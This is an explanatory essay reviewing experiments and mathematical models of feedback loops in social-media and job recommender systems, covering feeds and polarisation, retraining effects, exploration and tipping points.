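Before the X experiment, the best evidence came from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen users. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. But the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political opinions when they measured attitudes between two weeks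 and three months after the start.

Gauthier and colleagues point out that this result does not show that the algorithm has no effect on political views, although many people took it that way. Switching an algorithm off would have no effect if it had never changed anyone's opinion, but also if it had changed opinions years ago and the change had lasted. Meta's users already had the algorithmic feed, so the experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities. The experiment corresponds to the right-hand half of the table, where the X experiment also found no effect.

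This argument reconciles the two results, but it also makes persistence hard to refute, because any null result from switching an algorithm off is consistent with it. Evidence for persistence depends on tests that switch an algorithm on, which so far have covered about 1,200 people on one platform.

Gauthier and colleagues find some support in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook. Leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm, so it should have an effect even if switching off the algorithm does not. One experiment reduced political polarisation in 2018. Another, during the 2020 election, reduced net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who leave Facebook also lose everything else on it and gain time for other things, which could also explain these results.

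Another of the 2020 experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea that feeds change opinions through the accounts people follow. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a test with 23,377 users that cut what they saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The cut applied even to sources people already followed, so their past choices could not fully offset it. They saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitudes changed. The cut may have been too small, or opinions may last without continued exposure to like-minded sources.

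The platforms may also differ. People use X for politics more than they use most other services for it, and in 2023 its algorithm favoured one side. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might move individuals' opinions in opposite directions without changing the average.

### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website resembling YouTube and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in total. They exposed people to new recommendations and still found little change in their opinions, so persistence cannot explain every null result.

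In the first three experiments, each person began with an assigned video and then chose four more, one at a time, from lists of four recommendations. The balanced version offered two videos that agreed with the one just watched and two that disagreed, while the slanted version offered three that agreed and one that disagreed. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates got one at random. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

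Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The smallest effect they could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on the experiment. An effect of 0.04 would result if about one person in six moved one step on every five-point question. Most effects on opinions were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage. In that experiment, slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

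The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. It assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or did not, and found no difference between the effects of the two kinds of sequence. The videos' slant did have a modest effect on moderates, so the method could detect persuasion.

This null result is good evidence against the idea that a single session of slanted recommendations radicalises people. It is weaker evidence about recommenders in general, because the two versions led to such similar viewing that a null result is not surprising. Averaged over the first three experiments, people shown the slanted version chose a larger share of like-minded videos, by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for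 conservatives.

The website also left out features that might make an effect last. Participants could not subscribe to a channel and see its videos the next day, and the recommendations did not learn from each person's history. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small, susceptible group.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile or anti-democratic political posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that rearranged their algorithmic feeds on X. A language model scored each political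 post for eight kinds of hostile or anti-democratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four. The study had three days of normal use followed by seven days of treatment.

One experiment pushed the flagged posts far down the feed and cut people's exposure to them by 91 per cent. Afterwards, participants rated supporters of the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group did. A second experiment added such posts, which raised exposure by 23 per cent, and ratings fell by 2.5 degrees. Almost three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

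Both estimates are only just significant (p = 0.035 and 0.036). Judging by their margins of error, experiments of this size could reliably detect only shifts of about three degrees or more. When effects are close to the smallest a study can reliably detect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. But the matching effects in opposite directions make a fluke less likely.

Unlike the switch on X, this change had an effect in both directions. People who had used the algorithmic feed for a long time became warmer towards the other party when the extension demoted hostile posts, so any effect the feed had on their feelings was at least partly reversible. This is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' account, because moving to a chronological feed leaves hostile posts from followed accounts in place, while the extension demoted hostile posts regardless of who wrote them.

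The experiment did not test whether the change lasted. The final survey took place the day after the treatment ended, and the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also warns against generalising from short-term effects in the most heated phase of an election.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not get more than moderate ones. A recommender that learns from engagement might therefore show people more politics without specifically favouring hostility.

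A much longer experiment has since found effects of a similar size. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five alternative rankings, including one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another that added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees.

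There was no sign that months of treatment had a much larger effect than a week, as they should have if small changes in feeling fed back strongly into what people saw. The comparison is rough because the rankings differed and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Still, the result fits a loop gain below one better than one above it.

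### The loop over years

All these experiments had far too few participants to change the recommender itself. X trains its algorithm on the behaviour of its whole user base, so a few thousand people following new accounts would have almost no effect on it. The X experiment included a feedback loop for each participant, since someone who followed an activist would see more of that activist's posts, but not the larger loop in which the recommender retrains on the changed behaviour of millions of people.

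If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, the posts people write would change too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the Meta experiment could not capture how a ranking algorithm encourages people to write certain kinds of posts. Stray and colleagues make the same point about their own study. They expect a platform-wide change to bring larger benefits because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking, but they could not test this prediction.

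*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a long-running experiment in which Twitter kept a random group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The chronological group was close to the right control group for testing whether feeds change opinions, but the study didn't measure users' opinions. Surveys of this group and of users with the algorithmic feed could have shown whether their opinions drifted apart over several years.

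Even that comparison would not have measured the whole loop, because people on the chronological feed still read posts by authors who were competing for attention on the algorithmic feed. A full test would need separate communities, perhaps whole countries, each with a recommender trained only on its own users.

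## How retraining makes a temporary disturbance last

Researchers can disturb a feedback loop briefly and measure what effects remain, although nobody has run recommenders in separate countries to observe the whole loop. The clearest case comes from one of China's largest short-video platforms, which promoted videos telling people to go to sleep. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found that people in the group eligible for the promotion stayed up later, and still did so two months after it ended.

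### The sleep reminders

Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under 30 seconds, reminding viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform, which has more than 400 million daily users, randomly assigned 10 per cent of its registered users to a treatment group. For these users, it added a small constant to the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The boost switched off once a clip had appeared in a user's feed, so nobody received more than one boosted clip. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 others, all active on the first day.

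Most treated users never got a reminder, because the boost only made a clip more likely to be shown. About 18.5 per cent had one in their feed, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. Yet the treatment group as a whole used the app 14.75 per cent more late at night during the campaign, and 2.18 per cent more overall. If the whole effect came through the reminders, people who got one because of the boost would have nearly doubled their late-night use. That would be a surprisingly large response to a single clip, since the average user is served about 3,200 videos in eight days.

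The effect then faded, but slowly. These are the percentage differences between the two groups, which Luo and colleagues calculated from weekly totals:

| | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | 13.8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Total use | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | not significant |

The late-night effect halved as soon as the boost ended. After that it shrank by about 9 per cent a week, a rate that would halve it again in just over seven weeks. If we count each week as one trip round the loop, the loop gain was about 0.91. The evidence on total use is weaker, because some of the weekly estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

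The campaign may have worked as intended for one group. Among people who had not used the app late at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2 per cent lower in the treatment group, though the difference was only marginally significant.

### Evidence that the feed changed

Luo and colleagues could not observe the platform retraining its model, so they looked for signs of it in users' recommendations. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9 per cent larger share of recommendations for treated users than for the control group. The share was 2.5 per cent larger for anime, 2.4 per cent smaller for books, and only 0.6 per cent larger for celebrity entertainment itself.

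These are relative changes, and they are small. Games rose from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent of the feed, or less than one extra video a day. However, only about one in six treated users received a reminder because of the boost, so the change for those users could be six times as large.

The categories that gained most tended to be ones that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign. Luo and colleagues use this to argue against the main rival explanation, that the clips simply advertised celebrity content. Treated users played a larger fraction of the videos they were shown in almost every category, but the increase was no greater in celebrity-related categories, where an advertisement should have had the most effect.

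They also argue that persuasion or novelty would have worn off sooner and would not have changed the mix of unrelated categories. If the campaign had made people fonder of the app in general, they should also have watched more live streams, which are outside the short-video recommender, but they did not. The researchers accept that they cannot fully rule out this explanation.

The shift towards games in the feed data was almost exactly the same size during the campaign (3.85 per cent) as afterwards (3.89 per cent), and the shift away from books was similarly constant. If the recommender was learning from the campaign, we would expect the shift to be smaller at first. We would also see a constant gap if the treatment group happened to include slightly more gamers from the start. The published balance checks cover demographics and usage before the campaign but not the content of feeds, although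 the researchers had feed data from the previous week. So although there is strong evidence that late-night use stayed higher, the evidence that retraining caused this is only suggestive.

### The inaction zone

The proposed mechanism begins with an error that the recommender cannot easily detect. Suppose the ideal share of celebrity content for our viewer is 30 per cent, but the system estimates 10 per cent and shows her that much. Her reactions to those few videos reveal little about how many more she would like.

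In Luo and colleagues' model, the system combines its old estimate with the new evidence:

m₂ = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

where m₀ is the old estimate, θ is her true preference, and ω is the weight of the new data, which is greater when the data are more informative. The system changes its policy only if m₂ differs from m₀ by more than some threshold. The threshold represents the cost of retraining, engineering work and approvals. Estimates that fall within it are in the "inaction zone".

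Suppose the threshold is 5 percentage points and routine data have a weight of 0.1. The estimate moves from 10 to 12 per cent, a change too small to cross the threshold, so the feed stays the same and the next batch of data is just as uninformative. A campaign then forces more celebrity content into the feed. Her reactions are more informative, so the weight rises to 0.5 and the estimate moves to 20 per cent. This change crosses the threshold, so the system adopts 20 per cent as its new policy and keeps it after the campaign's boost ends.

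Because the model covers only three periods, it doesn't show that four batches of routine data would be enough to cross the threshold without any campaign, if the system kept them and added them up. The mistake can last only if the system discards routine data or the data contain almost no information. Routine data could be that uninformative if the service almost never showed her a celebrity video, but celebrity entertainment already made up 2 per cent of the average feed, or about eight videos a day.

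The mechanism also implies that the campaign should have most affected people whose feeds previously contained a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system's predictions would be least certain for them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

### A small regime change or a corrected error?

In theory, the inaction zone has most of the features of a regime change. Both 10 and 20 per cent are stable under routine data, a threshold separates them, and a brief push has a lasting effect. The platform's staff imposed the push that caused the abrupt change, but the system's own dynamics made the effect last.

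In the model, the campaign has a lasting effect only because the system was stuck on a wrong estimate and lacked the data to improve it, which the campaign supplied. If the system had already settled on 30 per cent, the campaign would have confirmed that estimate and the policy would have stayed the same. This differs from a lake with two stable states, where neither state is correct and a large enough disturbance can tip the lake in either direction.

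The steady decline in late-night use is also evidence against a new stable state, although an average over 100,000 people could hide lasting changes in some of them. Part of the decline may have come from the control group, because both groups' data train the shared parts of the model, which may have moved the control group's feeds towards the treatment group's.

"Error" here means only that the system mispredicted what people would watch. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was better off, and a viewer who is still awake at 4 a.m. might not consider her new feed an improvement, even if it predicts her viewing more accurately.

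### Exposure first, outcomes later

A disturbance can also last because users save choices they made during it, as people on X did when they followed new accounts. On Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts, workers favourite job templates, such as a restaurant's reusable description of a dishwashing shift. When the restaurant posts a shift from that template, everyone who favourited it gets a notification, and the first to apply gets the work.

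Timee's usual recommender shows each worker the 16 templates she is most likely to favourite. Many workers therefore favourite the same popular templates, some of which rarely offer work. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that scores each template. The score rises when the firm posts shifts, rises further if they go unfilled, and falls as the template receives exposure. Templates with higher scores are eligible for more places in workers' lists.

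From 12 January to 11 February 2026, Timee used the new recommender in Aomori prefecture and kept the old one in neighbouring Iwate. The researchers also simulated the switch over a longer period, using a model based on 2024 data from Hokkaido:

| | Field, one month | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers shown each active template | Up by 0.57 a day | Rises and settles by about round 25 |
| Matches between workers and shifts | Up by about 9 a day | 60% of the gain by round 25, 85% by round 75 |
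| Subscribers per template | No detectable change | Still adjusting after 200 rounds |
| Share of posted places filled | No detectable change | Eventually rises from 67% to 82% |
| New favourites | No detectable change | Falls quickly |

The field experiment shows that exposure changed within a month. The delayed improvement in filling shifts is a prediction from the simulation, whose rounds do not correspond exactly to days. The simulation's prediction about new favourites was also wrong, because it did not account for workers tiring of the same template. Real workers were less likely to favourite a template they had already seen, and the new recommender repeated templates less often.

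The increase in matches is hard to interpret because the share of posted places that were filled did not change. Either firms in Aomori posted more places, or the count includes only matches made through recommendations, some of which replaced matches that workers would have found by searching. Because each group had only one prefecture, any local event that month could also have affected the result.

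### Random exposure and weighted clicks

Designers can deliberately add small disturbances to a recommender. The simplest form of exploration fills a few recommendation slots with randomly chosen items, so that clicks on them do not depend on the model's earlier predictions. This weakens the feedback loop through the model, but in Jiang and colleagues' simulation of changing interests, a little randomness sped up the drift.

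Random items are often bad recommendations, so designers also try to correct the data they already have. One method, inverse-propensity weighting, divides each click by the chance that the user would be shown the item. Suppose a page has room for one film, and on each of 1,000 visits the recommender shows a comedy with probability 0.9 and a drama with probability 0.1:

| | Times shown | Clicks | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
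|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 900 | 180 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 200 |
| Drama | 100 | 30 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 300 |

The raw log contains six times as many clicks on the comedy as on the drama. The weighted totals estimate how many clicks each film would have received if the page had shown it on every visit, and the drama's total is higher.

In this example, dividing clicks by showings would give the same answer. Weighting becomes necessary when some people are more likely than others to be shown the item. Suppose the service shows the drama to 80 of 100 drama fans, 40 of whom click, and to 10 of 100 other viewers, one of whom clicks. The plain click rate is 41 out of 90, or 46 per cent. The weighted total is 40/0.8 + 1/0.1 = 60 clicks from 200 people, or 30 per cent, the correct rate for the whole audience.

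Weighting amplifies noise. In the table, five extra clicks on the drama, which could easily happen by chance, would raise its weighted total by 50. If the recommender showed the drama once in 1,000 visits, one click would count as 1,000. If it never showed the drama, there would be no clicks to weight. Weighting therefore depends on exploration and on the service recording the probability of each showing.

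Sinha and colleagues tried to correct ratings without such records. In their model, the recommender inflates the strongest patterns in the ratings most, so the correction shrinks those patterns most. When they applied it to the Music Lab data, their measure of outside influence was correctly higher for the experiment that sorted songs by downloads (0.15) than for the one that showed them in random order (0.11), even though the method makes strong assumptions.

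It is also unclear how well corrections hold up over repeated retraining. Stoecker and colleagues found 24 studies that tested this, but 54 per cent of them measured only performance, such as click rates, and did not check whether the results had become fairer.

### Exploration on a live service

The most detailed production tests come from Google. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. In the first, the treatment group's feeds had places reserved for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these places and competed normally. The researchers counted only what happened after that point.

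With exploration, 119 per cent more videos got over 100 further positive reactions within a week. Over three months, the number passing 10,000 rose by 48 per cent, and the number passing 10 million by 54 per cent. So some videos that would have stayed obscure under the ordinary system became major hits.

This is good evidence that the usual loop misses popular material, but it does not show that exploration makes popularity more equal. The number of successful videos rose by about 50 per cent at every level from 10,000 reactions upwards, so popularity among them was about as unequal as before.

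To test whether users benefit from a larger supply of successful videos, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This is indirect evidence that a larger supply helps, since hiding random videos is not quite the opposite of discovering new ones.

They then tested a subtler kind of exploration for six weeks. Normally, the platform ranks a video by the predicted chance that the user will finish it. The test system instead drew a score at random from a range around that prediction, and the range was wider when the model was less certain. New and unpopular videos had wider ranges, so they occasionally ranked near the top. Positive reactions to videos less than an hour old rose by 1.5 per cent, users reacted positively to 1.25 per cent more topics, and the number of satisfied daily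 users increased.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the loop

Su and colleagues note that exploration often appears neutral or even harmful in ordinary A/B tests. Suppose exploration reduces each user's viewing by two minutes a day because some unfamiliar videos are poor. If the service explored for all users, the resulting data would improve recommendations enough to add ten minutes per user, for a net gain of eight.

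A test might apply exploration to only half the users but train one model on both groups' data. If this smaller amount of exploration adds five minutes for everybody, the explorers gain three minutes overall and the control group gains five, so the test shows a two-minute loss from exploration. The loop's benefit doesn't appear in the result because both groups receive it. Similarly, if a new algorithm gradually made the data narrower, both groups' recommendations would get worse and the test would show little difference.

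The sleep-reminder experiment could detect a lasting effect despite the shared model because the platform also keeps a separate representation of each user, based mainly on that user's own history. An A/B test can detect feedback through these representations, but it misses much of the feedback that passes through shared data.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* describes a test that boosted recent videos in a quarter of countries. Viewing of recent videos also rose in countries without the boost where users had watched much the same content as users in the boosted countries. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if data from the boosted countries had leaked into the model. In the paper's simulations, sharing data sometimes made an algorithm's success rate look nearly ten times as high as it really was.

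Keeping the two groups' data apart can introduce a new bias, because having less data may hurt one algorithm more than the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes full separation as often infeasible. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping all the data but weighting each record by how likely it is to have come from each group, which is similar to the click weighting described above.

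Su and colleagues' first experiment split the videos as well as the users, so that 5 per cent of users explored their own 5 per cent of the catalogue. If those users had explored the whole catalogue, their clicks would have been too sparse to change it much. The later six-week test was an ordinary A/B test with 0.3 per cent of traffic in each group, so its gains probably leave out most of the benefit of what the platform would learn if everyone explored.

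## Where models predict thresholds

Tests on live services miss much of the feedback loop, so predictions of sudden change come mostly from mathematical models. In some of these models, the loop's behavior changes abruptly even though every part of it responds smoothly.

### How a smooth loop can produce a jump

One equation is enough to show the mechanism:

x(t+1) = tanh(g·x(t) + h)

In an illustrative model, the feed settles where x = tanh(g·x + h). Here x is the lean of a feed or an opinion, from −1 (all drama) to +1 (all comedy), g is the strength of the loop, and h is a constant outside push, such as a home page that favours comedies. The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. Near zero it is almost a straight line with a slope of one, so when h is zero, g is the loop gain of the linear equation. Nobody has fitted this model to a real service.

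Without a push, any lean dies out at g = 0.9, and only x = 0 is stable. At g = 1.1, zero is unstable, and the feed settles near +0.5 or −0.5, depending on which side of zero it starts. These two states move away from zero continuously as g rises above 1, and at g = 1.01 they are only at about ±0.17. Mathematicians call this pattern a pitchfork bifurcation. The change can be steep, but there is no jump, and lowering g brings the feed back along the same path.

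A jump can occur when the loop is strong and the push changes. With g fixed at 1.5, the settled states are:

| Push h | Lower state | Tipping point | Upper state | Small disturbance left after one round (lower state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.86 | 0 | +0.86 | 39% |
| 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.21 | +0.89 | 54% |
| 0.20 | −0.65 | −0.50 | +0.92 | 87% |
| 0.21 | none | none | +0.92 | – |

A feed just below the tipping point falls to the lower state, and one just above it rises to the upper state. As h increases, the lower state and the tipping point move closer together until they meet and vanish at about h = 0.208. Raising h from 0.20 to 0.21 therefore moves a feed from about −0.65 to +0.92. To bring it back, h must fall below about −0.21, where the upper state vanishes in the same way. This pattern, called a fold bifurcation, produces both a jump and hysteresis.

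The jump is in the value where the feed settles, which it can take a long time to reach. After h rises to 0.21, the feed takes about 55 rounds to move from −0.65 to −0.50, and then about 20 to move the rest of the way. If each round took a week, engineers would see about a year of slow drift and then a rapid switch, with no change in the settings near the date of the switch.

### A stronger message that backfires

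Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, find a fold bifurcation in a model of a community whose members all receive the same constant message. Nothing in this first case learns from the users, so it has no feedback loop through a recommender. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the sender wants to bring everyone to 1. In each round, a person's opinion becomes a mix of their contacts' opinions and their own response to the message:

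response = u·exp(−α(u − x)²)

where u is the strength of the message, x is the person's current opinion, and α sets how quickly the response fades as the message gets further from that opinion. In terms of the tanh equation, α plays the part of g and u the part of h.

With α = 4, the threshold is u = 0.7835. Below it, a community that starts in agreement ends up at u. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, and the starting opinions determine which one the community reaches. At u = 0.9, the formula gives outcomes of 0.9 and about 0.05, with a tipping point near 0.55. If everyone starts at 0.5, they therefore fall to about 0.05, whereas with a milder message of u = 0.7 they would rise to 0.7.

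Opinions jump when a community has already rejected a strong message and the sender then softens it. At the threshold, the lower state vanishes and opinions rise from about 0.22 to 0.78. Slowly strengthening the message again would not reverse this. A sender who slowly raised u from zero would never see a jump, because opinions would follow the message all the way up.

The lower state depends on the questionable assumption that people who reject the message move towards neutrality instead of keeping their opinion. This happens in the model because their response is close to zero. If the response were x + (u − x)·exp(−α(u − x)²), a rejected message would leave people where they were. A community in agreement could then settle only at u, and the threshold would disappear. People far from the message would move towards it very slowly instead of getting stuck.

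The threshold also disappears when the sender tailors the message to each person. The best policy in the model is to send a message a little ahead of the person's current opinion. With α = 4, someone at 0 gets a message of 0.35, and someone at 0.5 gets one of 0.68. Everyone then reaches 1 from any starting point. This policy requires the sender to know each person's opinion and not to overestimate their tolerance for distant views.

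Grünter and colleagues give every user the same α, include no noise, and do not estimate α from platform data. They leave differences between users to future work.

### One reader and a news feed that learns

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, close the loop for a single reader. She starts with a prejudice between −1 and 1 and receives one article at a time, either for or against some policy. Her new opinion is a weighted average of her prejudice, her current opinion and the article's position. She is more likely to click on articles that match her opinion, and the recommender mostly shows whichever position has had the higher click rate so far. Her opinion settles, on average, at

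(a·p ± b(1 − 2ε)) / (a + b)

where p is her prejudice, a is its weight, b is the weight of each new article, and ε is the chance that the recommender shows the position with the lower click rate. The sign depends on which position takes the lead.

In one of the paper's settings, where a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a reader with a prejudice of 0.33 settles at 0.52 if articles in favour take the lead and at −0.08 if articles against do. If the articles were random, she would settle at 0.22, so the recommender shifts her opinion by 0.30 in one direction or the other. In the simulations, most opinions ended up more extreme than the prejudices they started from.

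This distortion falls linearly as exploration increases, from 0.33 at ε = 0 to zero at ε = 0.5, where the articles are random. The click rate also falls smoothly. If articles in favour lead, the formulas give a click rate of 73 per cent at ε = 0.05, 65 per cent at ε = 0.17 and 50 per cent with random articles. De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users for 30 rounds and found a similar trade-off, with more random content reducing both polarisation and engagement.

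The closest equivalent to g is (1 − 2ε)b/a, but no value above zero is safe. The recommender favors the leading position however small its lead, so even a reader with no prejudice ends up on one side. In the tanh loop, by contrast, small leans die out when g is below one. A recommender that responded only weakly to a small lead would probably also have a safe range.

The possible outcomes still change at a threshold. Either position can keep the lead only if the reader's prejudice lies within ±(b/a)(1 − 2ε), which is ±0.45 in this setting. Outside that range, only the position that matches her prejudice can. Rossi and colleagues report that their simulations match this cut-off very well.

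Their formulas imply that a gradual change in exploration could cause a jump, although they did not test this. Suppose the reader with a prejudice of 0.33 has settled on the "against" side and engineers slowly raise ε. Her opinion reaches zero at ε = 0.17. Above that value, articles in favour get more clicks and eventually overtake those against in total clicks, and her opinion then moves to about 0.44. Lowering ε again would probably not reverse the change. The switch could take a long time because the recommender counts every click since the beginning.

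The model has only one reader, who has no friends and no other source of news. Randomness makes individual paths fluctuate, but the two outcomes remain distinct. Rossi and colleagues chose the weights rather than estimating them from a real news service.

### Users who cut back

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* uses a similar rule for opinions but lets users stop clicking. In its main example, a platform keeps recommending content at +1 to a user whose innate opinion is −1. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at about 0.38. If she halves her clicking after every block of eight rounds, she eventually stops clicking and her opinion returns to −1. If she instead clicks less only when her opinion has drifted by more than 0.1 at the end of a block, she can stay close to her innate opinion without leaving the platform.

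The weight of the recommendation corresponds to g here. The settled opinion of a user who always clicks changes smoothly with this weight, and there is no second stable state. However, the paper assumes that people return to their innate opinion once they stop clicking, which rules out lasting changes of opinion. Its parameters are illustrative, not estimated from a platform.

When the platform tries a random recommendation every 18 rounds, the opinions of people who are still clicking shift suddenly. The new content causes these shifts, not a threshold. The flexible user's habits are less reversible than her opinion, because her rule can only reduce her clicking. A single unwelcome random recommendation could therefore make her permanently less active.

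### Groups that agree or divide

Phase transitions appear more often in models of whole groups. The term comes from physics and means a change in a system's overall state when a setting reaches a critical value. In *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information* (De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano, 2020), each person starts with one of two opinions, assigned at random. At each step, one person copies either a random member of the group or, with probability λ, a personalised source. The source tends to repeat whichever opinion that person has held more often, and each update strengthens this tendency.

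Without the personalised sources, chance eventually brings everyone to the same opinion. A small amount of personalisation makes this happen faster, because the sources amplify whichever opinion is ahead. With more personalisation, different people's sources settle on different opinions, and the group stays divided.

So λ plays the part of g, but its critical value depends on the size of the group. When the sources reinforce opinions strongly and λ is below one half, the critical size is

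N = (1 − λ)² / λ⁶

By this formula, the largest group that reaches agreement is about 810,000 people at λ = 0.1, 10,000 at λ = 0.2 and about 670 at λ = 0.3. For a billion people, a λ of about 0.03 would be enough to prevent agreement. That last figure means little for a real platform, because the model assumes that everyone is equally likely to copy everyone else.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the change as a crossover, not a sharp transition. Near the critical size, chance leads some simulated groups to agree and others to divide. *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (2022) extends the model to many opinions. In this version, the critical λ falls towards zero as the population grows, and the transition becomes very sharp. But the share of opinions that survive seems to grow continuously in large populations, which is closer to a pitchfork bifurcation than to a fold.

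The two-opinion model also has a threshold for the size of the majority. Once the sources have hardened, a majority wins everyone over if its lead exceeds λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.2 the required lead is 25 percentage points, so a group split 65–35 becomes unanimous, but one split 60–40 stays divided.

The model describes whether agreement forms, and it does not imply that a group which already agrees could suddenly stop agreeing. In such a group, everyone's source repeats the same opinion, so raising λ would change nothing. De Marzo and colleagues suggest looking for the critical size in real communities that have to choose between two options, but they do not estimate λ or test the prediction.

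### Thresholds without jumps, and jumps without thresholds

Some models have a threshold but no second state to jump to. In Mariano and Frasca's model, designers who put too much weight on engagement can make opinions unstable. In one of their examples, the optimal policy shows a user content η times as strong as her own opinion on each of two linked topics. If η is 2.2 and the link between the topics has strength 0.1, the faster-growing pattern of opinion doubles about every 2.3 units of time. Growth is slower nearer the threshold. Because the model is linear and sets no limit on opinions, crossing the threshold makes them start to grow gradually and without bound.

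In this model, the engagement weight has the same role as g, and nobody has estimated it either. Mariano and Frasca say that the social links, the links between topics and people's attachment to their beliefs would all have to come from data.

Change can also look abrupt without a threshold. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate a platform with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round, the platform gives a recommendation to 40 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. Everyone else leaves, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size. By these rules, the first group's share should fall to about 10 per cent in roughly 22 rounds. It falls fastest at the start, by about 2.5 percentage points a round, so someone who sees a chart of an even split collapsing immediately could easily infer a tipping point. But the first group would shrink even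 if it started with 90 per cent of the users.

Hysteresis does not prove that there is a fold either. In Zeng and colleagues' simulation of film popularity, it arose because films lost the data the recommender needed to suggest them.

### What could smooth a jump away

Noise makes the timing of a jump unpredictable but does not necessarily prevent the jump. In the tanh example, a feed in the lower state has to move by 0.86 to reach the tipping point when h = 0, but by only 0.15 when h = 0.20. A chance run of popular comedies could then tip the feed before the push reaches the threshold.

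Differences between users can hide individual jumps in a smooth average, as when shoppers each switch to a narrow routine in a different month. If 1,000 viewers had thresholds spread evenly between h = 0.10 and h = 0.30, raising h by 0.01 would tip about 50 of them and move the average lean by roughly 0.08. This smoothing depends on the viewers' feeds being independent. If viewers influence one another, through friends or a shared model, the first to tip may cause others to tip, and the average could still jump.

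New or random content weakens the feedback loop. In the tanh example, if a third of the feed did not depend on its past lean, the effective g would fall from 1.5 to 1 and the second state would disappear. Several of the opinion models above include random recommendations, but none includes a growing catalogue. A Tsinghua University research feature on *Human–AI adaptive dynamics drives the emergence of information cocoons* (Piao and colleagues, 2023) describes people's access gradually narrowing to a few topics. It recommends random exploration and negative feedback as ways out, but one of the researchers warns that people can struggle to escape on their own.

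### Looking for early warnings

A system close to a fold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect ecologists call critical slowing down. In the lower state of the tanh example, 39 per cent of a disturbance remains after one round at h = 0, and 87 per cent at h = 0.20. If small random disturbances arrived in every round, raising h from 0 to 0.20 would make successive readings more alike and more than triple their variance.

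A platform could look for this by repeating the same small randomised disturbance from time to time. After the sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform, for instance, the effect on late-night use shrank by about 9 per cent a week. Engineers can't tell from that one figure whether a threshold is near, but they would have reason to worry if the same test gave 6 per cent a year later and 3 per cent the year after.

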